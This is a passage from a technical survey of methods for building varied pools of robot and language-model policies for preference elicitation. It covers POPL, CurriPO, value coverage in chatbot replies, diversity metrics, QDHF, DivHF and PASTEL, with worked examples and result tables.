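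The three policies pass nine, three and eight answers. Ranking them by passes would put the third policy, which is careless, well ahead of the second, which suits the cautious minority. Under lexicase selection, the outcome depends on which of the ten answers about the route comes first. The first policy wins 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The third never wins, because the answer about the parcel always removes it while a better policy is still available.

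Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also prove that, if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal on the recorded answers. In outline, any policy that passed all the same answers and more would serve the group at least as well, so it would be the group's best policy instead. But a policy can be Pareto-optimal without being anyone's favourite. Mistakes can also keep bad policies in the pool. If a twelfth customer clicked on the dropped parcel by accident, that answer would come first in one shuffle out of 12, and the careless policy would win.

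The variety in POPL's population comes from conflicts between earlier users' preferences. If no user was ever able to express a view about noise, selection does not favour policies that keep the robot quiet. In the experiments, the policies' competence came largely from imitation. The researchers trained them to copy recorded runs before selection began, and POPL then adjusted only the last layer of each network. A policy can agree with a user's answer by favouring certain actions and still fail to reach the goal.

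The simplest experiment involved two groups with conflicting preferences. Each option has a value a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a to everyone, and options from 0.8 upwards are worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average utility is therefore a for every option, which hides the conflict, and maximising it selects the option at 1, which is worthless to half the population. The researchers used POPL to learn a set of reward functions, then picked one for each group using a few new answers from that group. POPL's set contained a suitable function for each group, while a standard Bayesian method produced one for only a single group.

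Two further experiments tested policies. In a small grid world with two doors to the goal, one simulated group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door. POPL found policies for both. A comparison method trained 500 policies on the same mixed answers but left one group without a suitable policy. On simulated robot-arm tasks, one group wanted speed and the other wanted slow, safe movements. Over ten repetitions, POPL's best policy for each group and its best compromise between the groups tended to score higher than the comparison method's.

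The answers in these experiments came from formulas. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used real people's answers only in a test with language models, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The average of POPL's reward functions scored the harmful response to a manipulative prompt higher in 17.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25.1 per cent for ordinary training on the mixed data. Accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.1 per cent compared with 68.2 per cent. This test evaluated the scoring of responses, so it provides no direct evidence about a pool of policies.

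### Reaching one user's policy through another's

Even a perfect record of what a user wants does not guarantee that training will find the policy. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this problem with simulated running and hopping robots. Each scripted user had a target, such as a particular speed, and their satisfaction with a behaviour d was

g = exp(−((d − target) / tolerance)² / b)

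where b sets how quickly satisfaction falls. If the tolerance and b are both 1 and the target speed is 5, a robot moving at 4 gives a satisfaction of 0.37. At a speed of 1 the figure is about one ten-millionth, and a little more speed hardly changes it. If the reward model learned from the user's answers is similarly flat at low speeds, a slow robot gets little guidance on how to improve. In the experiments, training directly for a target speed of 5 left satisfaction at 0.001 even after 3.2 million steps.

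Kim and Choi therefore use the policy for an easier user as the starting point for a harder one. Their method, CurriPO, fits a reward model to each user's answers and begins with one untrained policy. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run every stored policy briefly and score it with every user's reward model. The score is a percentile, so 0.6 means that the policy does better than 60 per cent of a collection of recorded clips, by that user's standards.
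2. Find each user's coverage, which is the best score that any stored policy achieves for them. Set aside users whose coverage is below 0.6.
3. Among the rest, take the user with the lowest coverage. Start from the stored policy that suits this user best and train it further on their reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.
4. Store the new policy and keep all the old ones. Stop when every user has a coverage of at least 0.9 or the training budget runs out.

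Suppose three users want speeds of 1, 3 and 5 and have coverages of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3. The method sets the third user aside and trains a policy for the second. That policy is faster than any stored so far, so it may raise the third user's coverage to 0.65. Training for a speed of 5 can then start from a robot that already runs at 3. At the end, each user gets the stored policy that their reward model scores highest.

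The table gives average satisfaction for 100 users who answered without mistakes. The second column shows the results of training a separate policy for each user from scratch. The third shows the results when each user could take the best of all those policies, including ones trained for other people.

| Robot and preferences | Own policy only | Best of all users' policies | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|
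| Runner, speed | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.512 |
| Runner, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.233 | 0.319 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.415 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.280 |

A wider choice among existing policies added at most 0.027, while CurriPO added 0.09 to 0.16 to the figures for users' own policies. The main problem was therefore approximation error, because the pool lacked the policies people wanted. Across all settings, CurriPO achieved 1.2 to 2.1 times the satisfaction of the strongest alternative. Its training budget allowed at most 24 new policies for the 100 users, and training took 1.6 hours instead of 22 or more.

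Satisfaction depended heavily on the order of training. When Kim and Choi shuffled the order of the same intermediate users, satisfaction at a target speed of 5 fell from 0.445 to 0.128. Removing the coverage limit of 0.6, and so admitting users with very low coverage, reduced average satisfaction across eight settings from 0.365 to 0.208, although any limit between 0.5 and 0.7 worked about equally well. Forcing every new policy to start from the previous one, instead of from any stored policy, reduced satisfaction on the first task in the table from 0.512 to 0.311.

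The gains were largest for users whom direct training had failed. On that same task, the least satisfied of the 100 users scored 0.235 with CurriPO and 0.001 with direct training. Average scores of 0.3 to 0.5 are still far from full satisfaction. The users were simulated with formulas, though the advantage persisted when the researchers added several kinds of error to their answers, including randomly reversing one label in ten.

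These experiments are limited evidence about tasks without a written reward, for two reasons. First, CurriPO's users judged clips from robots that the researchers had trained on hand-written speed rewards, and POPL's recorded runs in the robot-arm tests also came from policies trained on known rewards. Without such rewards, designers would have to get their first varied clips some other way. Second, CurriPO served the same users whose answers had built the pool. A new user with similar tastes would probably do well, but someone who wanted a speed outside the earlier users' range might find nothing suitable.

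### Asking a language model for several answers at once

A language model is a policy that maps a prompt to a reply. People usually compare individual replies instead of whole models, and the replies they see strongly influence what the model can learn in training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, no choice among them can reveal a preference for a reply that draws on faith.

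A survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose among four short replies in their own language (in India, Hindi or English). One was the ordinary reply of Meta's language model Llama 3.3. The other three came from the same model but expressed different values. Two took opposite sides of a value dimension, and the third was balanced.

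Seventy per cent of the prompts concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. On the first dimension, for example, a participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of these scores. People in every country were widely spread around the balanced position, and the countries were more alike than one might expect from the choice of dimensions.

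Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged where each reply fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models were both secular-rational and self-expressive. To measure the overlap with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of participants scored at least that high on both. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

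#### Coverage in sets of four

Developers usually get several replies by sampling. The model picks each word partly at random and produces each reply independently. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values in the replies, since they can differ in wording but express the same values.

The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a reply less likely to appear in a set that already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a model to write four replies together that represent diverse values, without specifying which values. The table shows how many sets of four included at least one reply expressing a given value, averaged over the models.

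| Value | Ordinary sampling | Four replies written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Ordinary sampling could in principle reach the same coverage with more replies, but the cost would be high. If each reply has an independent probability q of being traditional, a set of n contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Coverage of 15 per cent at n = 4 implies that q is about 0.04. Reaching 60 per cent would then take 23 replies, far more than most people would want to read. The true number is probably higher, because some prompts almost never elicit a traditional reply, so extra samples help little there.

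#### What training can learn from each set

A second experiment tested whether better coverage helps training. It took its prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations and preferences, and compared three sources of candidate replies:

- ordinary sampling from Llama 3.3
- PRISM's original replies, which came from ordinary sampling of 21 different models
- four replies that Llama 3.3 wrote together

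For each of the four values, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best expressed that value. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models towards the value with four methods: putting ten examples in the prompt, training on the chosen replies, training on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, and reinforcement learning. The same judge then compared the steered model's replies with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no change.

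With ordinary sampling, win rates for the three training methods stayed close to 50 per cent, even when the replies came from 21 models, because the models tended to give replies with the same outlook. If all four candidates are equally secular, choosing the most secular one teaches the model little. Win rates rose to around 70 to 90 per cent when one model wrote the candidates together. They also improved for secular-rational and self-expressive values, which the models already favour.

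#### How far the result reaches

The study covers two value dimensions, which the researchers favoured partly because people disagreed about them most in a smaller preliminary study. People may also differ over length, humour or bluntness, which neither the 41 per cent nor the coverage figures measure. The models were current in early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The spread among people is also partly due to chance. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and the main analysis excluded choices of Llama's ordinary reply. Americans chose that reply 61 per cent of the time, which would leave a typical American with only five or six choices across both dimensions. With so few choices, a person with moderate views can end up far from the centre, whereas each model's position is an average over many more replies.

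The excluded choices also raise a question about competence. People chose the ordinary reply between 35 per cent of the time, in India, and 61 per cent, in the United States, whereas random clicking among four options would select it 25 per cent of the time. The researchers left these choices out because the ordinary reply usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, giving those values two of the four places. That may explain part of its popularity. But the other three replies came from a request for different perspectives, much like the one in the training experiment, and people may have found them less helpful.

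The training experiment cannot settle this, because the judge considered only which reply expressed a value more strongly. A model could win by moralising in every reply, even when the user wanted travel tips. The judge was also imperfect, scoring 86 per cent on the first dimension and 78 per cent on the second on 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand. Using the same judge for labelling and testing keeps the comparison between candidate sources fair, but a steered model may have partly learned the judge's biases. No person rated the steered models in this comparison.

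Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries for a public dataset called Community Alignment. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates come from asking the model for varied replies, and the fourth is its ordinary reply, so annotators can choose that one if they find the others forced or unhelpful.

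## Comparing one pool with another

Researchers have proposed many scores for comparing pools of policies, and these scores can rank pools differently even when the pools are drawn from the five robot policies. Suppose the designers already have A and B and can add one more policy. C is the only useful addition for users with linear utilities, because D is never the best choice and E is nearly the same as A. The table gives seven common scores, explained below, for each possible pool. Higher is better for every score except worst-case regret.

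| Score | A, B | A, B, D | A, B, E | A, B, C | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 9.90 | 8.67 | 6.60 | 6.63 | Variety |
| Determinant | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.0007 | 0.35 | Variety |
| Cells filled | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | Variety |
| Quality-diversity score | 11 | 12 | 11 | 17 | Variety and competence |
| Hypervolume | 32 | 32 | 32.7 | 48 | Variety and competence |
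| Expected best utility | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.29 | Both, given a distribution of users |
| Worst-case regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Both, given a range of possible users |

### Distances within the pool

The simplest score is the average distance between all pairs of policies in a pool of n:

mean distance = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs

For the robot, d is the straight-line distance between two policies' scores for speed and gentleness. D is 8.06 from both A and B, while C is 5 from each, so adding D gives a higher average distance than adding C. D is far from the others because it scores badly on both. Distance alone can therefore favour a policy that no one would choose. It also barely separates C from the near-duplicate E.

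*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that this average can be very misleading. For 16 points in a square with sides of length 1, putting four points in each corner gives the highest possible average distance, 0.91, while a visibly more varied arrangement scores 0.71.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a score that penalises duplicates. It first converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

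k(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / (2l²))

The length scale l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities, which measures the volume the policies span. For two policies with similarity k, it equals 1 − k², so it is close to 1 if they are very different and 0 if they are identical. One exact duplicate makes the determinant zero for a pool of any size.

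In their example, five equally good policies for a small task lie at the corners and centre of a square. Replacing the central policy with a second copy of a corner policy raises the mean distance from 1.93 to 2.05 but reduces the determinant to zero. With l = 5, the robot's determinant also reveals the problem with E, but it still ranks D well above C. No other value of l would reverse that order, because D is further than C from both A and B.

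DOMiNO's objective, another distance score, can favour a pool in which two policies are almost identical. It is half the sum of each policy's squared distance to its nearest neighbour, which gives 47.6 for A, B and E but only 37.5 for A, B and C. A and E are almost identical, but B is so far from both that its squared distance makes up for this. A competence threshold would not help, since E passes the same threshold as A and B.

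Mironov and Prokhorenkova require a diversity score to rise when any distance rises, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the existing scores they examined meets all three requirements. The determinant, for example, can rise from 0.278 to 0.312 when two of three items become more similar. They constructed two scores that meet the requirements, but these take too long to compute for practical use.

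### Filled cells and their rewards

MAP-Elites suggests two other scores. Coverage is the share of behaviour cells that contain a policy. The quality-diversity score, or QD-score, adds up the rewards of the best policies in those cells:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-score = Σ (reward of the best policy in each filled cell)

The table splits speed and gentleness at 5, which makes four cells, and uses the average of the two features as the reward. C and D each fill an empty cell, so they raise coverage equally. D adds only 1 point to the QD-score, while C adds 6. E falls in the same cell as A and adds nothing.

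The QD-score takes competence into account, but many poor policies can still outweigh a few good ones. Six policies as weak as D, each in a new cell, would add as much to the score as C does. Rewards must also be non-negative, or filling a cell could lower the score.

*AutoQD* (2025) uses a different combination, the average reward multiplied by the Vendi score. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct policies in the pool, so three identical policies score 1 and three with nothing in common score 3. To compute it, divide the table of similarities by n, find its eigenvalues λ (numbers that describe how the similarities group together), and calculate

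Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

With the same similarities as before, the pool of A, B and D has a Vendi score of 2.84, and the pool of A, B and C has a score of 2.29. Multiplying these scores by the pools' average rewards, 4.0 and 5.7 respectively, gives 11.4 and 13.0, which reverses the order.

Scores can also diverge as a pool grows. *QD-Rec* (2026) evolves a collection of recommendations. In its experiments, the collection kept growing after about 100 evaluations, but the mean distance between entries hardly changed. A language model decided whether each new entry was novel by comparing it with its nearest neighbours. The likely explanation is that the model admitted distinct entries within the range the collection already covered.

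### What the pool is worth to users

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a pool dominates. For two objectives, draw a rectangle from a reference point to each policy's scores and measure the total area they cover, counting overlaps once:

hypervolume = area of the union of all the rectangles

With the reference point at zero, A and B each cover an area of 18 and overlap by 4, so together they cover 32. D lies inside both rectangles, so it adds nothing, while C adds 16. A dominated policy can never raise the hypervolume. The hypervolume can be calculated without any information about users.

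*Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the reference point should be a carefully chosen lower bound on every objective. This choice can change which pool scores higher, even though the policies and their value to users stay the same. With the reference point at zero, A and C cover 42, while A and B cover 32. With it at −10 on both objectives, A and B cover 312, while A and C cover 292.

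Expected best utility measures that value directly. It is the value of an offer, as calculated earlier for pairs, extended to the whole pool and averaged over users' weights w:

expected best utility = E[ max over the pool of u(π; w) ]

Variety matters only if some user benefits from it. Adding C to A and B raises the hypervolume by half, but it raises the average by only 0.04 if speed weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

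Expected utility can also rise much more than hypervolume. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies for the water reservoir, one round of training almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30 per cent. They recommend scores based on utility, which need a good estimate of how preferences vary between users. If every customer had a speed weight below 3/7, for example, B alone would be worth as much as all five policies.

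*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different version for a single network that takes the weights as an input. This version averages the utility of the policy the network produces for each set of weights, even if the network could produce a better policy for those weights. A poor match between weights and policy therefore lowers the score, as it would lower a real user's utility.

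Worst-case regret looks at the user whom the pool serves worst:

worst-case regret = max over users of [u(best achievable) − u(best in pool)]

Calculating a pool's maximum regret requires only a range of possible users, not how common each kind is. If all utilities are linear, the maximum regret for a pool of just A and B is 0.5. But a user who judges a robot by the lower of its two scores would have a regret of 4, because C is worth 6 to this user and A and B are worth only 2 each.

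A related score, the ε-indicator, is the smallest ε such that every policy on the Pareto frontier has a counterpart in the pool that is at most ε lower on each objective. It is also 4 for A and B. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that it limits the worst loss but gives no information about the average loss.

Calculating worst-case regret also requires knowing the best achievable policies, which researchers seldom do. Hayes and colleagues suggest using the combined results of all the compared methods instead. This is practical, but it leaves out any good policy that every method missed. If no method had found B, a pool of A and C would appear to have no regret, although a user who cares only about gentleness would lose 3 points without B.

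### Learning from people what counts as different

When designers can't list what users care about, they must rely on distances or cells, and someone has to decide which differences matter. In October 2023, two research groups proposed learning which differences matter from people's judgements of similarity. People can give these judgements more easily than they can write a formula, but the judgements don't show what people like. For example, someone may see that two robots take different routes and not care which robot they get.

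Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, describe a method called QDHF. It works as follows:

1. Show an evaluator three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first.
2. Describe each solution by a list of features, such as a robot's position at each moment, and learn a formula that turns the list into a point on a two-dimensional map. Adjust the formula until distances on the map agree with the answers.
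3. Divide the map into a grid and run MAP-Elites with its squares as the behaviour cells.
4. At 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the way through the run, ask about solutions found so far, adjust the map and sort the solutions into cells again.

The adjustment in step 2 minimises a triplet loss. If the evaluator says that the first solution is more similar to the second than to the third, and their map positions are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the loss is

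loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here D is distance on the map and m is a safety margin. Suppose the first solution is 3 units from the second and 1 unit from the third, and m is 0.5. The loss is 2.5, so training moves the first solution closer to the second and further from the third. If the distances were swapped, the loss would be zero and the map would not change.

#### QDHF's results on robots and images

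The researchers tested QDHF on a robot arm with ten joints and on a robot in a maze. In both tasks, the relevant difference between solutions was where the arm or robot ended up. A program that knew these positions answered 1,000 similarity questions for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table shows coverage on a grid of the true positions. "Found" includes every solution found during the search, and "kept" includes only those in the final pool.

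| Behaviour measure | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned without answers (best of four versions) | 63% | 20% | 47% | 24% |
| QDHF, all questions at the start | 63% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| QDHF, questions in four rounds | 77% | 60% | 51% | 27% |
| True positions | 80% | 80% | 53% | 53% |

QDHF nearly matches a search that uses the true positions when every solution found is counted. The gap is much larger among the solutions that the search kept, which are the ones a user chooses from, especially in the maze. The learned map was good enough to guide the search, but the search often discarded solutions that it would have kept using the true measure. Spreading the questions over four rounds helped greatly with the arm, probably because the first answers are about random solutions that look little like the later ones.

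The third test used images from the generator Stable Diffusion instead of policies. A model called DreamSim, trained on people's judgements of 20,000 sets of three images, supplied 10,000 similarity answers. QDHF and the comparison method each generated 2,000 images per prompt and kept 400. The comparison method kept the 400 that best matched the prompt according to an automatic score. The two sets matched the prompts about equally well, but the mean distance between images was 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for the comparison method. DreamSim also measured this distance, which gave QDHF an advantage.

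Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared sets of 16 images for 100 prompts, with 50 ratings per prompt. They preferred QDHF's set in 58 per cent of ratings and the other set in 32 per cent, and found QDHF's set more varied in 67 per cent. These ratings do not depend on DreamSim's distance measure. However, the raters judged whole sets, while elicitation ends with one choice. A person may prefer a varied set without finding a better favourite in it.

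#### Diversity from Human Feedback

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, ask a fuller question about each set of three solutions: which two are most similar, and which two are most different? Their method, DivHF, trains a neural network to turn a recording of a robot's movements into a short list of numbers, and MAP-Elites uses these numbers to define its cells. If solutions 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and 1 and 3 the most different, the network learns by making this probability as high as possible:

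P = exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃))

Here s is the similarity between two solutions' lists. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with similarity in place of utility and λ in place of β.

The experiments used four simulated walking robots. The true measure was the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and a program used it to answer 25,000 questions for each robot. The researchers also trained the same network on the same answers with QDHF's triplet loss. In the table, accuracy is the share of new sets for which the network identified both pairs correctly. Guessing would give an accuracy of 17 per cent. The last three columns give the QD-score as a percentage of the QD-score obtained with the true measure.

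| Robot | Accuracy, DivHF | Accuracy, triplet loss | QD-score, DivHF | QD-score, triplet loss | QD-score, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| Two-legged walker | 66% | 56% | 50% | 53% | 30% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 72% | 61% | 35% | 33% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 31% | 31% | 48% | 29% | 40% |

DivHF always did better than the network trained without answers, but it achieved at most half the QD-score obtained with the true measure. Its advantage over the triplet loss was small except on the humanoid. The comparison doesn't fully test QDHF, because all the questions were asked before the search, and QDHF's own results suggest that spreading them across the search matters.

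Accuracy also did not reliably predict the final pool's QD-score. On the half-cheetah, a simpler version of DivHF identified both pairs only 35 per cent of the time, yet its QD-score was 60 per cent higher than the main version's. Ding and colleagues had found a close link between accuracy and QD-score on the robot arm, and suggested using accuracy to decide when there are enough answers. The half-cheetah result is a reason to be cautious about that advice.

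Neither group asked a person to compare two policies. At ten seconds a question, 25,000 answers would take 69 hours, too long for one user. Designers would have to combine answers from many people and use one measure of difference for everyone. But people may disagree about what counts as different, just as they disagree about what they prefer. A customer with a sleeping baby may notice a large difference in noise between two robots that seem identical to everyone else. Wang and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work.

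Several later methods avoid the questions. *AutoQD* derives its behaviour measures from policies' occupancy measures without human labels. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model proposes the behaviour measures, and QD-Rec uses a language model to judge novelty. The first two check coverage against expert-written measures, so their results show agreement with the experts' idea of difference, which users may not share.

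### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of pools for elicitation should give every method the same number of candidates. Adding a policy can never lower the hypervolume or the expected best utility, and can never raise the determinant, so differences in size can hide differences in quality. For simplicity, Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare only sets of equal size. In the robot's table, only the three pools of three can be compared fairly, since the pool of just A and B has the highest mean distance and determinant of all.

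The methods should also have the same training budget. A method that trains 14 policies and keeps six has more chances to find good ones than one that trains only six. The budget should include the runs that measure each policy's features. Hayes and colleagues recommend thorough separate tests before anyone chooses a policy, because estimates from training can be noisy or biased. Without such tests, a method that picks the policies with the best of many noisy estimates will tend to overstate the value of its pool.

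Theעvalue of adding a policy to a pool depends on the question budget, because users may not be able to find the best policy in the pool. Suppose speed weights are spread evenly and users make no mistakes. With one question, the best option is to ask users to compare A and B, which gives an average utility of 7.25 whether or not the pool contains C. A second question can then compare the winner with C, which raises the average to 7.29.

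Finally, each pool should be tested on the same simulated users, with the same utilities and the same rate of mistakes. Some of these users should have non-linear utilities, since a test with only linear ones would undervalue C. The main result should be the users' average loss after questioning, split into approximation error and selection error.

Published comparisons meet some of these conditions:

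- **Equal pool size and training.** In the image experiment, Ding and colleagues fixed both the number of images generated and the number kept. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills* matches population size and the number of evaluations. Neither measures how well a user does after answering preference questions.
- **Equal pool size only.** Kim and colleagues' test of PALM met this condition but let PALM train more policies than the simpler methods.
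- **Equal answers.** Wang and colleagues gave DivHF and the triplet loss the same 25,000 answers, and QDHF used the same number of answers whether it asked them at the start or in four rounds. These answers taught the methods about similarity, not about one user's preferences.
- **Simulated users.** Milani and colleagues compared PASTEL with two other methods, VIPER and RDPS, on how well the final policies matched synthetic preferences and how many questions they needed. PASTEL changes its pool during questioning, so the result reflects both the candidates and the choice of questions.

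Zahavy and colleagues state that they do not compare DOMiNO with other work or claim that it is better. Its policies would suit a comparison between pools, because DOMiNO can train pools of the same size with and without the diversity reward. Running one elicitation method on both pools, with the same simulated users and number of questions, would measure how much the extra variety benefits users.

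## Adding new candidates as the user answers

Designers who build the whole pool before the first question have to guess which trade-offs users will want. Some methods instead generate new candidates between questions, using the answers so far to decide where to search. Once the example user has chosen B over A, the designers could look for other gentle robots and might find one that scores 3 for speed and 8.8 for gentleness. This user would value it at 7.06, slightly more than B. But if the user picks A by accident, which happens in 6 cases out of 100, the search would produce fast robots that this user does not want.

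### How PASTEL generates and compares trees

Milani and colleagues, who published PASTEL in October 2025, observed that earlier methods for producing readable policies collected feedback only after training had finished. PASTEL works with policies in the form of decision trees and alternates between asking questions and searching for new trees:

1. Train an expert policy on the task reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.
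2. Fit decision trees that imitate the expert, using an algorithm called VIPER, in which the expert repeatedly corrects the tree's choices. Do this with several limits on the tree's depth, and keep every tree produced along the way, not just the best one.
3. Measure four features of each tree.
4. Remove the dominated trees.
5. Choose a pair of trees and ask the user which they prefer.
6. Update three separate estimates of the user's weights.
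7. For each estimate, evolve new trees that score highly under it, and add them to the pool. Return to step 4 until the questions run out.
8. Let each estimate vote for the tree it values most, and recommend the winner.

The initial trees get their competence from the expert and their variety from different depth limits and stages of training. Step 2 does not reward trees for behaving differently, so two trees of the same size may behave similarly.

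The search in step 7 uses an evolutionary algorithm because a decision tree has no parameters that can be adjusted smoothly. In each generation, the algorithm chooses each parent by drawing a few trees at random and taking the one with the highest estimated utility. It may swap branches between two parents. It then randomly changes the resulting trees by altering a test or an action, rebuilding a branch by imitating the expert again, or replacing a branch with a single action. In the published algorithm, every search starts from the initial trees, so all later candidates derive from the first pool.

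For each pair, PASTEL works out how each possible answer would change its three estimates. It measures the cosine similarity of the two results for each estimate, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, and picks the pair with the lowest average similarity. The table shows this rule applied to the delivery robot, with one estimate of (0.5, 0.5) and a step size of 0.05.

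| Pair | Estimate if the user picks the first | Estimate if the user picks the second | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.325, 0.675) | 0.78 |
| A or D | (0.504, 0.501) | (0.104, 0.451) | 0.85 |
| C or B | (0.576, 0.443) | (0.376, 0.593) | 0.94 |
| A or E | (0.503, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.503) | 1.00 |
| C or D | (0.502, 0.502) | (0.252, 0.252) | 1.00 |

The rule picks the pair A and B and avoids the near-duplicates A and E. But it ranks A and D above C and B, although at these weights the user would choose A over D about 99 per cent of the time. Fisher information gives the opposite order, with 11.5 for C and B and 0.5 for A and D. They differ because PASTEL's rule gives both possible answers equal importance, however unlikely one of them is. Removing dominated trees first prevents this error by taking D out of the pool, but a tree that is only just undominated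 could still cause it.

### Which parts of PASTEL mattered

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In PotholeWorld, it changes lanes on a three-lane road to avoid potholes. The features were the tree's reward, depth and number of leaves, plus whether the tree tests a particular input (in CartPole) or takes a particular action (in PotholeWorld).

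The users were synthetic, with 35 sets of weights that divided the total among the four features in steps of 0.25. Each set was run with three random seeds, for 105 runs per task. Fifteen of the sets put no weight on reward, so those users would accept a tree that performs badly as long as it had the right shape. Each user answered 20 questions in CartPole or 40 in PotholeWorld.

The researchers scored each recommendation by its true utility to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. To set the ends of the scale, they ran the evolutionary search with the user's true weights and again with the opposite weights. A score of 1 means that the tree is as good as the best one the search could find using the true weights. The scores do not account for any better trees that the search cannot reach.

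On both tasks, PASTEL did better than VIPER, which picks the tree with the highest reward, and RDPS, which compares the current favourite with a random challenger and keeps the winner. In PotholeWorld, RDPS began with good recommendations but barely improved with more questions. The researchers then removed or changed one part of PASTEL at a time. The table gives average scores and standard errors.

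| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| Initial pool only, no new trees | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, evolution afterwards | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
| Dominated trees left in | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| Random choice of pairs | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

Choosing pairs at random made almost no difference, and leaving in the dominated trees made results worse by 0.01 to 0.02. The supply of new trees mattered more, but in different ways on the two tasks.

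In CartPole, the initial pool was good enough to learn from but lacked the trees that many users wanted. Recommending from that pool scored 0.887. Asking all the questions about the same pool and then evolving new trees raised the score to 0.986, as good as the full method.

In PotholeWorld, the initial pool already contained fairly good trees for most users, since recommending from it scored 0.935. Yet evolving new trees after all the questions lowered the score to 0.716. Milani and colleagues attribute this to the initial trees' poor coverage of the high-quality region, which meant that users compared only inferior trees and the method had poor weight estimates to guide its search. The full version keeps adding better trees as the user answers, so later answers are more useful.

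This explanation does not fully account for why the evolved trees were worse than those already in the pool. A likely reason is that a rough estimate can rank a few existing policies correctly and still misdirect a search for new ones. Suppose the robot's pool contains only B and C, and the method estimates the example user's speed weight at 0 instead of 0.3. It still correctly recommends B. But a search guided by that estimate would favour a new robot with a speed of 0 and a gentleness of 9.1, which is worth only 6.37 to the user, compared with 6.9 for B. If the user can compare the new robot with B, they will choose B 63 per cent of the time, and that answer raises the estimated speed weight. If the search happens after the last question, there are no further answers to correct the estimate.

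Milani and colleagues did not test different initial pools, for example by comparing trees of one depth with trees of several depths, or the final trees with all the intermediate ones. Poor initial coverage is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the PotholeWorld result. If it is correct, giving the questions-first version a better initial pool should close most of the gap.

The researchers also report that PASTEL copes well with unreliable answers, but their difficulty settings appear to be reversed. They label β = 10 easy, β = 30 medium and β = 50 hard, yet in their formula, as in the Bradley–Terry model used here, a larger β makes answers more reliable. When two trees differ by 0.05 in utility, a user picks the better one 62 per cent of the time at β = 10, 82 per cent at β = 30 and 92 per cent at β = 50. PASTEL beat RDPS in all three cases, but unless the formula or the labels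 contain a misprint, the "hard" users made the fewest mistakes. The main results used β = 10, the least reliable setting.

PASTEL took about five minutes to run 20 questions, and RDPS took one minute. This is fast enough for a live session, whereas ICPL's volunteers had to wait hours between rounds. But decision trees for two small tasks take much less computation to produce than policies for walking robots, and these experiments did not test with real people whether the extra trees help.

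### Keeping questions close to the current policy

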